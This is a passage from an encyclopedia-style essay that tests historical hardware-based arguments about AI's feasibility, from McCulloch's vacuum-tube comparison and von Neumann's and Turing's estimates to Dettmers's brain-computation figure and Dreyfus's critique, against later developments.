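# Hardware-based judgements about whether AI is possible, and how they turned out

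## What a hardware argument claims, and how it can be tested

A hardware argument is an inference about whether, or when, a machine could be intelligent, based on the number, speed, arrangement or power consumption of its physical parts. Researchers have made such arguments since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, some to show that artificial intelligence (AI) was out of reach and others to show that it was close. They usually compare the machine with the human brain.

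The same fact about hardware can lead to very different conclusions. A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and even a fast one produces only a few hundred a second. A transistor, the tiny switch used to build chips, can change state billions of times a second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues from this gap that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human, even if the work of one spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used the slowness of neurons to argue that brains don't work like conventional computers. People react within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in sequence, so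 a brain that looked up and carried out one instruction after another would be far too slow.

Both could be right, because the supplement is about how fast a machine could think once somebody knows what it should compute, while Feldman's point is about how brains must be organised. Much of the disagreement over hardware comes from people mistaking one kind of claim for the other.

### The brain in numbers

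The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer; the 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives both figures. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the total to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women, and its results imply an average between 61 and 73 billion.

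Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Most estimates put the number of synapses at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) in the whole brain, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Firing rates need more care, because a neuron's maximum rate is far above its average. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, took slices of cortex from surgical patients and drove 92 fast-spiking cells with electric current until their spikes began to fail. The cells' maximum sustained rate averaged 338 spikes a second, and the fastest cell sustained 641. The supplement's figure for the fastest neurons, a hundred a second, is therefore too low. Using 338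 instead cuts the 10,000-fold advantage to about 3,000-fold, which barely weakens the argument. Most neurons in the cortex are not fast-spiking. In the 2026 study *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, kept up with 20 electrical pulses a second but not with 50 or 100.

Neurons' average firing rate in ordinary life is even lower, because every spike uses energy. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the brain's energy use as about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts. Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike a second.

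These quantities can be used to estimate how much computing power it would take to imitate a brain. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Converting this to computing power requires an assumption about how much arithmetic each arrival represents. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, the strength or "weight" of that synapse. A computer can imitate this with one addition, which counts as one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. The estimate for the brain is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

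Every factor in that product is open to challenge, and some of them matter far more than others:

| What changes | Synapses × events per second × FLOP per event | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the simple model) | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 0.1–1 × 1 | 10¹³–10¹⁵ |
| Neurons average 100 spikes a second | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 100 × 1 | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Each spike takes 40 operations | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 0.1–1 × 40 | 4×10¹⁴–4×10¹⁶ |
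| The computer updates every synapse each millisecond, spike or no spike | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 1 | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |

Each of these variations has a serious basis. Many older estimates used an average near 100 spikes a second, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar proposed the 40 operations to capture how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. Some brain simulations do update every millisecond. The top of the last row is 100,000 times the bottom of the first. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of ten, and the number of events counted per second at each synapse accounts for the remaining factor of 10,000. The dispute over the number of neurons changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

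Including more biological detail can raise the estimate further. Dettmers (2015) pointed to findings that the branches of a neuron process information as well as carry it, and held that this alone adds several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). His total was about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This kind of calculation shows what a writer believes about neurons, but it is a weak measurement of the brain. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a 2013 paper that repeats an estimate of at least 10¹⁷, warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

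### Serial and parallel

Hardware arguments often confuse operations per second with switching speed. A machine works serially when it does one operation after another, and in parallel when it does many at once. The brain is slow and massively parallel, and each of its synapses is a separate physical component. A conventional computer has a von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory. Its few processing units are very fast and work through the operations in turn. Feldman observed that almost all the hardware in such a machine is memory, which sits idle until the processor accesses it.

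A worked example in the online discussion of a 2024 essay, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, shows why a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI runs on it. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, ticks about 1.75 billion times a second and has, by the example's estimate, some 564,000 units that can each multiply and add at every tick. The language model GPT-3.5 has far more weights than that, so giving each weight its own unit, as the brain does with its synapses, would take about 310,000 times as much silicon. Such a machine might run a million times faster than a brain. Existing chips instead use the same units for different weights in sequence, which loses much of the apparent speed advantage.

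Comparing clock rates alone also leaves out the energy needed to move data. Fetching two numbers from memory may take about 64,000 times more energy than adding them on a chip, according to figures in the 2026 paper *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) found that sending signals accounts for most of the cortex's energy use too.

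### Four claims that sound alike

The strongest claim is that no machine can match the brain. Carlsmith, who assumes the opposite, lists J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose among those who have disputed that computers could do so, though not all such doubts are based on hardware. A single working counterexample would disprove this kind of claim, but no number of failed attempts could prove it.

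A narrower claim is that AI is impossible on one kind of machine but may be possible on another. *AHaH Computing*, a 2014 paper, starts from an IBM simulation of a cat-sized cortex that ran on 147,456 processors. At 20 watts each, they would draw 2.9 megawatts, and a human-sized cortex running in real time would need over 7 gigawatts, some 350 million times what a brain uses. The paper concludes that simulating a brain on von Neumann machines is impractical. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary computer learning to do everything people do by a method that simulates no neurons.

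Other hardware arguments are about when machines will match the brain. Dettmers complained that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had based his predictions on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated them, but he did not argue that machines could never match the brain. If the brain does a million times more computing than a forecaster assumed, the forecaster's date is too early, but the rest of the forecast may still be right.

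The optimistic hardware argument is that computers are powerful enough for AI, or soon will be, and so AI is near. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth in computing power and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He also discussed where the software would come from, which some arguments of this type leave out.

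### Necessary and sufficient hardware

An amount of hardware is necessary for a task if no machine with less could do it, and sufficient if a machine with that much could do it and needs nothing else. Claims that AI is impossible depend on some amount being necessary, while claims that AI is near depend on some amount being sufficient. An estimate of the brain's computing power does not by itself show that this amount is necessary or sufficient for AI.

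Carlsmith compares the brain to a bridge. Suppose a builder wonders whether she has enough bricks to cross a river, and the only bridge she can inspect contains 100,000. She can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, but not that 99,000 are too few, since a cleverer design might need a tenth as many. Similarly, the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough, but a single example doesn't establish the minimum. A pessimist who argues that AI is impossible because there is too little hardware needs that minimum, and Carlsmith remarks that it is generally harder to show that an amount is strictly required than that it is enough.

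The gap in the optimist's argument is software, which here includes trained networks as well as hand-written programs. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would match the brain's performance with the right software. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 delivered around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku around 4×10¹⁷, but he declined to conclude that human-level AI was close. A machine also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. Training a network also takes far more computing than using it. One image-recognition system needed about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ to learn how, a billion times as many.

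The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. By the multiplication above, simulating its nervous system should take very little computing power. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations.

Hardware does matter, and AI researchers around 2000 lacked the scale they needed. Progress had disappointed many people by then, and some of them blamed this shortage. Humphrys lists the idea under "Not Enough Stuff" in *History of AI*, his course notes at Dublin City University. He writes that parts of it began to come true after 2010, when much larger networks and much more data made a difference.

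### Keeping score

Judging an old claim fairly requires knowing exactly what the person claimed, which ability the claim concerned, what time frame it covered, and what has happened since.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites two predictions that show how much wording affects whether a prediction can be tested, though neither rested on hardware. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. This could be checked because it specified an ability and a date, and by 1980 it was plainly wrong. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. His date is clear enough, but "not too far" is too vague to test.

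A prediction and the reason given for it should be judged separately. Someone who in 1960 doubted Simon's prediction for 1980 because computers had too few parts would have been right, but that would not show that the number of parts was the obstacle. A claim should also be tested only within its scope. Feldman ruled out the conventional computer as a model of the brain but allowed that intelligence might in principle take many other forms, so a success by a conventional computer does not count against his claim.

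Finally, it matters whether a claim is about what a machine does or about what, if anything, it experiences. Carlsmith defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing, within an hour, code that solves it. Anyone can check whether the code works. He leaves consciousness out of the definition, since a system might match every output without being conscious, and no benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) could show whether it was.

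Claims that computers cannot understand are hard to test, because people use "understanding" for both an inner state and a set of skills. Mitchell objects to benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 machines had outscored people on that benchmark, but it tested only a narrow version of the ability in its name, and a system could do well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Her opinion of how far machines then were from the general ability applies to the systems of that year, but her objection to the names still holds. Unlike a prediction that no computer will ever pass a particular test, a prediction that no computer will ever understand cannot be disproved by any score, unless whoever made it also said what would count as understanding.

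## Calculations from the number of neurons, vacuum tubes and watts

The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes as switches. In a tube, a heated electrode gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a wire grid lets the current through or blocks it. Tubes were fast but bulky and hot, and a large machine of the 1940s had about ten thousand of them. Neurologists at the time estimated that the brain had ten billion neurons. This difference led to a well-known saying that a computer with as many tubes as the brain has neurons would need a skyscraper to house it, Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it.

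### Where the saying came from

Writers usually credit it to Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist who, with the logician Walter Pitts, described neurons as logical switches in 1943. He said something very close to it at least twice.

The first occasion was the Hixon Symposium at the California Institute of Technology in September 1948. According to Weatherby's *Digital Metaphysics* (2018), the mathematician John von Neumann, after whom the standard computer design is named, was in the audience. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, the paper he gave there, McCulloch said that von Neumann's tubes worked a thousand times as fast as neurons, so ten million of them could match a brain. But they would need Niagara Falls for current and the Niagara River to carry away the heat, though this version of the comparison doesn't mention a building.

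McCulloch added the building a few months later, when he addressed the American Institute of Electrical Engineers at its winter meeting in New York, held from 31 January to 4 February 1949. He told the engineers that "a large building could not house" a machine with one tube for every neuron in the brain, and again said it would need Niagara for power and cooling. *Electrical Engineering* printed the address that year as *The Brain Computing Machine* (McCulloch, 1949). This is the earliest printed version that can be traced, since the Hixon papers came out only in 1951. Neither text uses the word "skyscraper", and its origin in this comparison is unknown. *Computers*, a popular introduction (Halacy, 1962), described early plans for a brain-scale machine as big as the Pentagon, "equipped with its own Niagara".

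### Praise of the brain, and a complaint about tubes

McCulloch's Hixon paper opens by announcing that machines will replace brains and threaten thinkers with unemployment, so he was not arguing against artificial intelligence. In New York he blamed the vacuum tube, saying that engineers could not hope to compete with nature until they could print a tube's parts on plastic, with films one molecule thick between them. He added that the most exciting parallel at that moment was in the transistor, then about a year old. History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (2014) quotes him as saying at a 1955 symposium that nature had already supplied a working model, so nobody need ask whether machines could in theory do what brains do with information. He expected that matching this "twenty-five-watt computer" would take a long time.

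He ends the Hixon paper by denying that robots can have the joy of creating ideals, but this reservation is about experience and purpose, and he did not derive it from the number of tubes.

People who denied that machines could think often gave reasons other than the amount of hardware. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) quoted Howard Aiken, who built Harvard's computers: "They can't think any more than a stone." One of his reasons was that a mathematician had to do a great deal of hard thinking before a problem was ready for the machine, an objection that more or faster tubes would not have met.

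By the early 1960s, Mundy Peale, the president of Republic Aviation, was using the comparison as an argument against machines. Halacy quotes him telling a committee on the future of manned aircraft that pilots had nothing to worry about until unskilled labour could build, for $100, a computer the size of a grapefruit that ran on a tenth of a volt and stored 10,000 times as much as the largest existing machines. Peale was half joking, but parts of his specification can be checked. The AN/FSQ-7, the giant computer of the American air-defence system SAGE, had 256 kilobytes of main memory, according to MITRE, which worked on the system. Ten thousand times that is about 2.6 gigabytes. A cheap phone now stores far more, but it still needs more than a tenth of a volt, and airlines still employ pilots.

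### Working the sum

A vacuum tube used roughly 5 watts, so ten billion would use 50 gigawatts. The power stations on both sides of the Niagara River can generate between 4 and 5 gigawatts today, so McCulloch's 1949 machine would have needed about ten times their output. His 1948 machine, with ten million tubes, would have needed 50 megawatts, or about a hundredth of their output. He referred to Niagara Falls for both machines even though one had a thousand times as many tubes as the other, so the comparison was a figure of speech rather than a careful calculation.

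The AN/FSQ-7, a real vacuum-tube computer, gives a better idea of how large a machine with ten billion tubes would be. MITRE describes a SAGE site as having two AN/FSQ-7s, each with 60,000 tubes and 7,500 square feet of floor, and a 3-megawatt electricity supply. Including the rest of the equipment, that is 25 watts per tube if the supply fed both machines, or 50 if it fed only one. Ten billion tubes would be equivalent to about 167,000 AN/FSQ-7s. A machine of that size would cover about 45 square miles, nearly 200 times the floor area of the Pentagon, and draw 250 to 500 gigawatts. It would also have been impossible to keep running, because a million tubes would fail every hour if each lasted 10,000 hours.

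A modern version of the calculation uses the H100, the AI chip from the previous section. Nvidia says the chip draws at most 700 watts and has 80 billion transistors, so ten billion switches would be an eighth of the transistors on one chip.

| Switch | Power for each | Power for ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tube alone | about 5 watts | 50 gigawatts |
| Vacuum tube with its share of an AN/FSQ-7 | 25–50 watts | 250–500 gigawatts |
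| Single transistor in 1962, from Halacy | 0.1 watts | 1 gigawatt |
| Transistor on an H100 | about 9 billionths of a watt | 90 watts |
| Neuron (20 watts shared among 86 billion) | about 0.2 billionths of a watt | 2 watts |

The calculations were wrong to assume that the component would remain the vacuum tube. Switching to transistors did not immediately solve the power problem, because a brain-scale machine made of 1962 transistors would still have needed its own large power station. Most of the improvement came later, as manufacturers learned to put billions of transistors on one piece of silicon and made each one smaller and less power-hungry. The power needed per switch has fallen by a factor of about 500 million since the vacuum tube.

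The neuron count of ten billion held up much better. It was too low by a factor of about nine, which is small beside a factor of 500 million. But the saying also treats one neuron as one switch, and McCulloch knew that this understated what a neuron does. He told the engineers that a big nerve cell fires only on special combinations of signals from as many as a thousand incoming branches. Giving each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses a transistor instead would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, drawing about 1 to 9 megawatts. AI companies have run clusters of 100,000 such chips, so even this larger count is within reach, although engineers would still have to work out how to connect the switches.

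McCulloch also raised that problem. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had calculated that human chromosomes could carry at most as much information as one volume of an encyclopaedia, enough to specify the connections of about ten thousand neurons. The brain has a million times that many neurons. McCulloch concluded that people inherit only the general scheme and that chance and experience supply the rest, whereas an engineer building with tubes had to specify every connection.

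Some of the brain's neurons may also be there to compensate for the unreliability of others. McCulloch reported von Neumann's view that even a small computer could tolerate only about one error in 10¹² operations. Nerve cells make errors far more often, and the brain copes by sending signals along many parallel paths and acting only when they agree. In the eye, a hundred million receptors feed about a million cells that send signals to the brain. A machine with reliable parts might therefore need fewer switches than the brain has neurons.

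### Von Neumann's comparison

Von Neumann made the same comparison more carefully in notes for lectures he died before giving. The notes were published as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). According to the University of Houston's summary, the book's main question is how similar computers and brains are.

He compared neurons with vacuum tubes and early transistors on size, energy use and speed. Neurons were smaller by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹. They also used less energy, by about the same factor. He divided about 10 watts among 10¹⁰ neurons to get a billionth of a watt each, against 5 to 10 watts for a tube and a tenth of a watt for a transistor. But a neuron needed about a hundredth of a second to respond and recover, while a tube or transistor needed between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, so the artificial parts were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster.

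By multiplying these factors together, von Neumann found that neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as the artificial parts of the 1950s, for the same volume or the same power. He also inferred that nature's materials favour many slow parts working at once, while the engineer's materials favour fewer, faster parts working in turn. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a commentary on the book, presents this difference of architecture as his more fundamental conclusion. It became the starting point for a separate family of arguments.

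He did not conclude that machines could never think. As the commentary points out, he assumed that the nervous system could carry out the basic operations of arithmetic and logic, and so had the power of a universal computer, one that can run any program. He also thought the comparison of parts was inexact, because he believed that neurons mix digital signals with continuously varying analogue ones and so are not simply switches.

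The 10,000-fold advantage that von Neumann calculated for the brain has since reversed. A transistor on an H100 can switch about 17 million times as often as a neuron that takes a hundredth of a second to fire, and it uses about 40 times the power. By von Neumann's method, the chip is ahead by a factor of several hundred thousand. This overstates the chip's advantage, because most of its transistors don't switch on every clock cycle, and because one spike can affect thousands of synapses while one multiplication takes thousands of transistors. Still, anyone arguing that machines must fail because their parts are worse than neurons now has to use some other measure.

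### Speed without memory

The 1948 version of McCulloch's saying left out the need for memory, a problem the 1949 version avoided. It assumed that one fast tube could do the work of a thousand slow neurons by serving each in turn. But while the tube serves one neuron, the machine has to store the states of the other 999. It needs fewer switches only if it can store those states without using a switch for each neuron.

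Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that practical computer builders disliked McCulloch's analogies but agreed with him that the machines needed better memories. Harvard's newest computer at the time stored its numbers as magnetic dots on spinning aluminium cylinders, and Time considered its memory the best of any computer's.

Estimating the brain's memory was much harder. McCulloch supposed that people take in about ten mental snapshots a second, or some 10¹⁰ in a lifetime, and that each holds at most a thousand yes-or-no details, which gave a total of 10¹³ bits. Von Neumann assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in 14 bits a second for sixty years and that nothing is ever truly forgotten, which gave 2.8×10²⁰ bits. Both multiplied a rate of intake by a lifetime, but their results differ by a factor of nearly 30 million because they disagreed about what the brain records.

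### Turing: the hardware is nearly good enough

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of universal computers in the 1930s, reached the opposite judgement from similar facts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage would leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

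Turing knew of estimates of the brain's storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower end, and guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and only a small part for higher thought. This led him to a figure of 10⁹ bits, about half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought 10⁷ bits was already practicable. The parts of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought they probably didn't need to be any faster.

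The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce about 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the machine, if they discarded none of their work. He thought a quicker method was desirable, and suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

By 2000 an ordinary personal computer had around 10⁹ bits of working memory, as Turing had predicted, but no program could do what he had expected. Programs succeeded a quarter of a century late. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports five-minute tests in which judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time. When instructed to adopt a persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 56 per cent of the time, so both comfortably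 met Turing's standard.

Llama's published size is 405 billion weights, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5×10¹² bits, some 6,500 times Turing's estimate. He was also wrong about speed, at least for this kind of machine. Llama performs about two operations per weight, or roughly 8×10¹¹ in all, to produce each token, or word fragment. An AN/FSQ-7, which executed 75,000 instructions a second, would have needed about four months per token, even if each instruction had performed a full arithmetic operation and the machine had had enough memory.

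A program of 10⁹ bits may still be enough, since a much smaller program that nobody has found might also pass. No machine met Turing's standard by the date he predicted, and the systems that eventually did used far more storage and speed than he expected. He was right to doubt the idea of sixty programmers writing the program by hand. A training program set Llama's 405 billion weights from examples, which is much closer to his proposal for a machine that learns.

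### Dartmouth: the programs are the obstacle

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold a summer workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. Their proposal gave the field its name. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain. Still, they argued that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

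They were right that the programs were missing. Nobody in 1955 knew how to write one that could hold a conversation or recognise a face, and a faster computer would not have helped with that. But the remark now looks doubtful as a judgement about what mattered most. Meta reported using 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train Llama, which would have taken an AN/FSQ-7 about 16 trillion years. Even with today's methods, researchers in 1955 could not have trained a model on anything like this scale.

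The two shortages were also connected, because people learn which programs work by running them. An idea that needs a million times more computing than anyone has will look bad when someone tries a small version. The proposal assumed that talented people could solve the software problem on the machines they already had. That was true of some tasks, but people could see how well the methods behind the strongest conversational systems worked only by running them on much larger machines.

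### Dettmers: the brain as a far bigger computer

By 2015 computers had so many switches that comparing them with neurons one for one no longer gave much reason for pessimism about AI. Tim Dettmers, then a student of machine learning, revived the pessimistic argument by raising the estimate of how much computation each neuron does. He put the brain's total at about 10²¹ FLOP/s and inferred that a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence beyond human control or understanding, was unlikely this century.

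Even high values for the usual factors do not produce so large a number. With 10¹⁵ synapses, 100 spikes a second at each and 40 operations per spike, the result is 4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1/250 of Dettmers's total. Divided among 86 billion neurons, his total comes to about 12 billion operations a second for each one, although a typical neuron fires no more than about once a second. Nearly all of the computing must therefore happen inside the cell. On his account, a neuron is more like a small network than a switch, because its branches process signals before it fires.

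To get from this number to a conclusion about the century, he also needed computers to improve too slowly to reach it. On that point the argument has aged badly. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so a million of them have a combined peak of 10²¹. Together they would draw 700 megawatts, less than a fifth of what Niagara's power stations can generate. A working simulation would achieve only part of that peak, because the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. But the target is no longer remote, and most of the century is left. (In 2025 Dettmers made a different case, from the physical limits of chips.)

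Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, objected to the number itself, arguing that simulating a neuron's biology is different from running the algorithm that the neuron implements. To simulate a pocket calculator's circuits in full, for example, a computer would have to track the changing voltage at thousands of transistors through many tiny time steps, but to get the same answer it only needs to add the two numbers. If a neuron's branches and chemistry carry out some fairly simple operation, a machine can likewise perform that operation directly and ignore the rest. The roboticist Hans Moravec had relied on the same principle when he asked how much computing a program would need to do the retina's job, and he estimated that doing the whole brain's job would take only about 10¹⁴ operations a second.

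The objection shows that 10²¹ need not be the requirement, but it does not supply the right number. Nobody fully knows what algorithm a cortical neuron implements. The detail Dettmers counted could just keep the cell alive and send a signal through wet tissue, or it could be part of the computation. If it is, a machine that copied the brain's method would have to reproduce it in some form, and the saving would be smaller than the calculator suggests.

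A machine that uses a different method from the brain's does not need to match the brain's computing power. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, Llama needs about 8×10¹² FLOP/s, roughly a hundred-millionth of Dettmers's figure for the brain. So a machine can pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation with far less than 10²¹ FLOP/s. But conversation is only one of the things a brain does, and the comparison leaves out training, which takes far more computing. It is still unknown how much computing a machine would need to learn as quickly as a child does, or to control a body.

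## Arguments that serial digital machines have the wrong architecture

Von Neumann attributed the brain's parallel design and the computer's serial one to their different materials. In *The Computer and the Brain* he added that an engineer cannot freely swap one design for the other. Some steps need the results of earlier ones, so no machine can do all the steps at once. A machine that does parallel work in sequence nearly always needs extra memory to hold the intermediate results.

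He treated this as a question of design. Others took it as a reason to doubt AI, arguing that existing computers were the wrong kind of machine and that bigger or faster ones would be no better. Some objected that computers are serial, and others that they are digital. A digital machine represents everything with distinct states, such as on and off, whereas an analogue machine works with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages. A digital machine can be serial or parallel, so an objection to one property may not apply to the other.

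### Dreyfus against the digital computer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against digital machines in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the American research organisation RAND. AI was then mostly symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols, helped by rules of thumb called heuristics. Dreyfus saw quick early successes followed by stagnation. He called machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million, the field's clearest failure.

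Hubert Dreyfus thought existing AI programs lacked abilities that people use all the time, such as keeping many facts at the edge of awareness without examining each one. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish if it checked every fact that might matter, but it would sometimes miss the decisive one if it ignored most of them.

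A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context is made up of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. People cope by making each meaning only as precise as they need. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer, which accepts only definite information, would have to settle the meanings of all the words before it could settle the meaning of any one.

He concluded that digital computers could handle simple associations and simple formal systems such as logic, but only a little of chess and other complex formal systems. He thought they could not handle everyday activities, including using natural language and recognizing distorted patterns. Machines that could do these things, he wrote, "could not be digital computers". He also did not think parallel processing would help, because a parallel digital machine would still need unambiguous information.

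Dreyfus didn't rule out intelligent machines altogether. He took up a suggestion by Claude Shannon that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. He recommended that people and digital computers work together until somebody built one.

### Whether the brain is digital

In his later book, *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), he listed four assumptions behind the optimism about AI. Three were philosophical: that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be expressed as such rules, and that the world consists of independent facts. The fourth, which he called the biological assumption, was that the brain processes information through some equivalent of on/off switches. He thought this was a question for neuroscientists, and that they had already answered it.

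McCulloch and Pitts had treated neurons as switches because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Dreyfus replied that all-or-nothing pulses do not make the brain digital. A system is digital if each pulse stands for a separate symbol, but analogue if the information lies in the number of pulses per second, which varies continuously. He quoted von Neumann's view that the nervous system seemed to mix the two, and pointed to evidence that synapses combine incoming signals in a graded way before a neuron fires. He concluded that biology, insofar as it was relevant, counted against producing intelligence with digital computers.

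Dreyfus was right that a neuron is more than a switch, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A digital machine can represent a varying quantity as a number, to whatever precision the task needs. If random noise blurs a neuron's firing rate by one per cent, other neurons can distinguish only about a hundred levels, which seven binary digits can represent. In the passage Dreyfus quoted, von Neumann said that digital methods could handle everything the nervous system does, and doubted only that the nervous system used them.

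Dreyfus knew that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, but he argued that doing so could be impractical. He imagined a solution of ions, or charged particles, that performs some act of perception by settling into equilibrium. The liquid might settle in moments, but a digital computer might take centuries to solve the equations describing it. In his 1965 paper he added that nobody knew the equations for the brain, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long.

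This objection still applies to a complete chemical simulation of a human brain, but AI may not need one. Dreyfus conceded in the same paper that nothing in this part of his argument ruled out digital computers handling the same information in their own way. His claim that computers would fail depended on his arguments about context and relevance.

### What happened to Dreyfus's predictions

Dreyfus mentioned a way round his own argument. He wrote in 1972 that the brain might be a large array of randomly connected neurons, which a program could simulate. He thought this possibility did not help Herbert Simon's or Marvin Minsky's case, because such a program would not work by heuristic rules. He was right about their methods, but the systems that eventually succeeded were simulated networks of this general kind, with connections that are not random. An artificial neural network consists of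 many simple units, each of which adds weighted signals from other units and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to write down the rules.

A modern language model deals with the circle of context by repeated approximation. Given "the boat drifted towards the bank", it starts by assigning each word a provisional list of numbers. It then repeatedly revises all the lists together, using the other words each time, so no word's meaning has to be settled before the others. The numbers for "bank" come to represent a riverside rather than a business. The network's weights determine how strongly each part of the input affects the result, so it doesn't check a list of possibly relevant facts. Like a human bettor, it can still miss the jockey's quarrel if nothing in its input or training reflects it.

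In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look shorter. Dreyfus expected a machine that scanned the figure point by point to register the lines as equal, "with no suspicion of illusion". In 2013 Astrid Zeman and colleagues trained a computer model of the visual system to classify lines as long or short, and it made an error similar to people's.

His other example was the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. He thought a digital machine could not interpret it first one way and then the other. But in 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard described a network with a group of units for each interpretation. As Fodor and Pylyshyn explain in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, units in the same group excite each other and units for rival features inhibit each other, so the network has two main stable states.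 A digital computer can easily simulate this network. Dreyfus had presented the flip as something that could affect behaviour, and a network can reproduce that part, though it doesn't follow that the computer experiences seeing a cube.

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile draft reply by the AI researcher Seymour Papert, reports that Dreyfus also argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind was fast enough to win 13 of 29 matches against human players, though it lost every match against the most advanced ones.

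Dreyfus's prediction that digital computers could not handle natural language or varied patterns was therefore wrong. His criticism of symbolic AI was much better, because he saw that programmers would not capture everyday competence by listing facts and rules when leading researchers expected to do so within a generation. The AI historian Daniel Crevier later wrote that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The same article quotes Dreyfus's 2007 remark, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up," which was fair about symbolic AI but not about digital computers.

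### The hundred-step constraint

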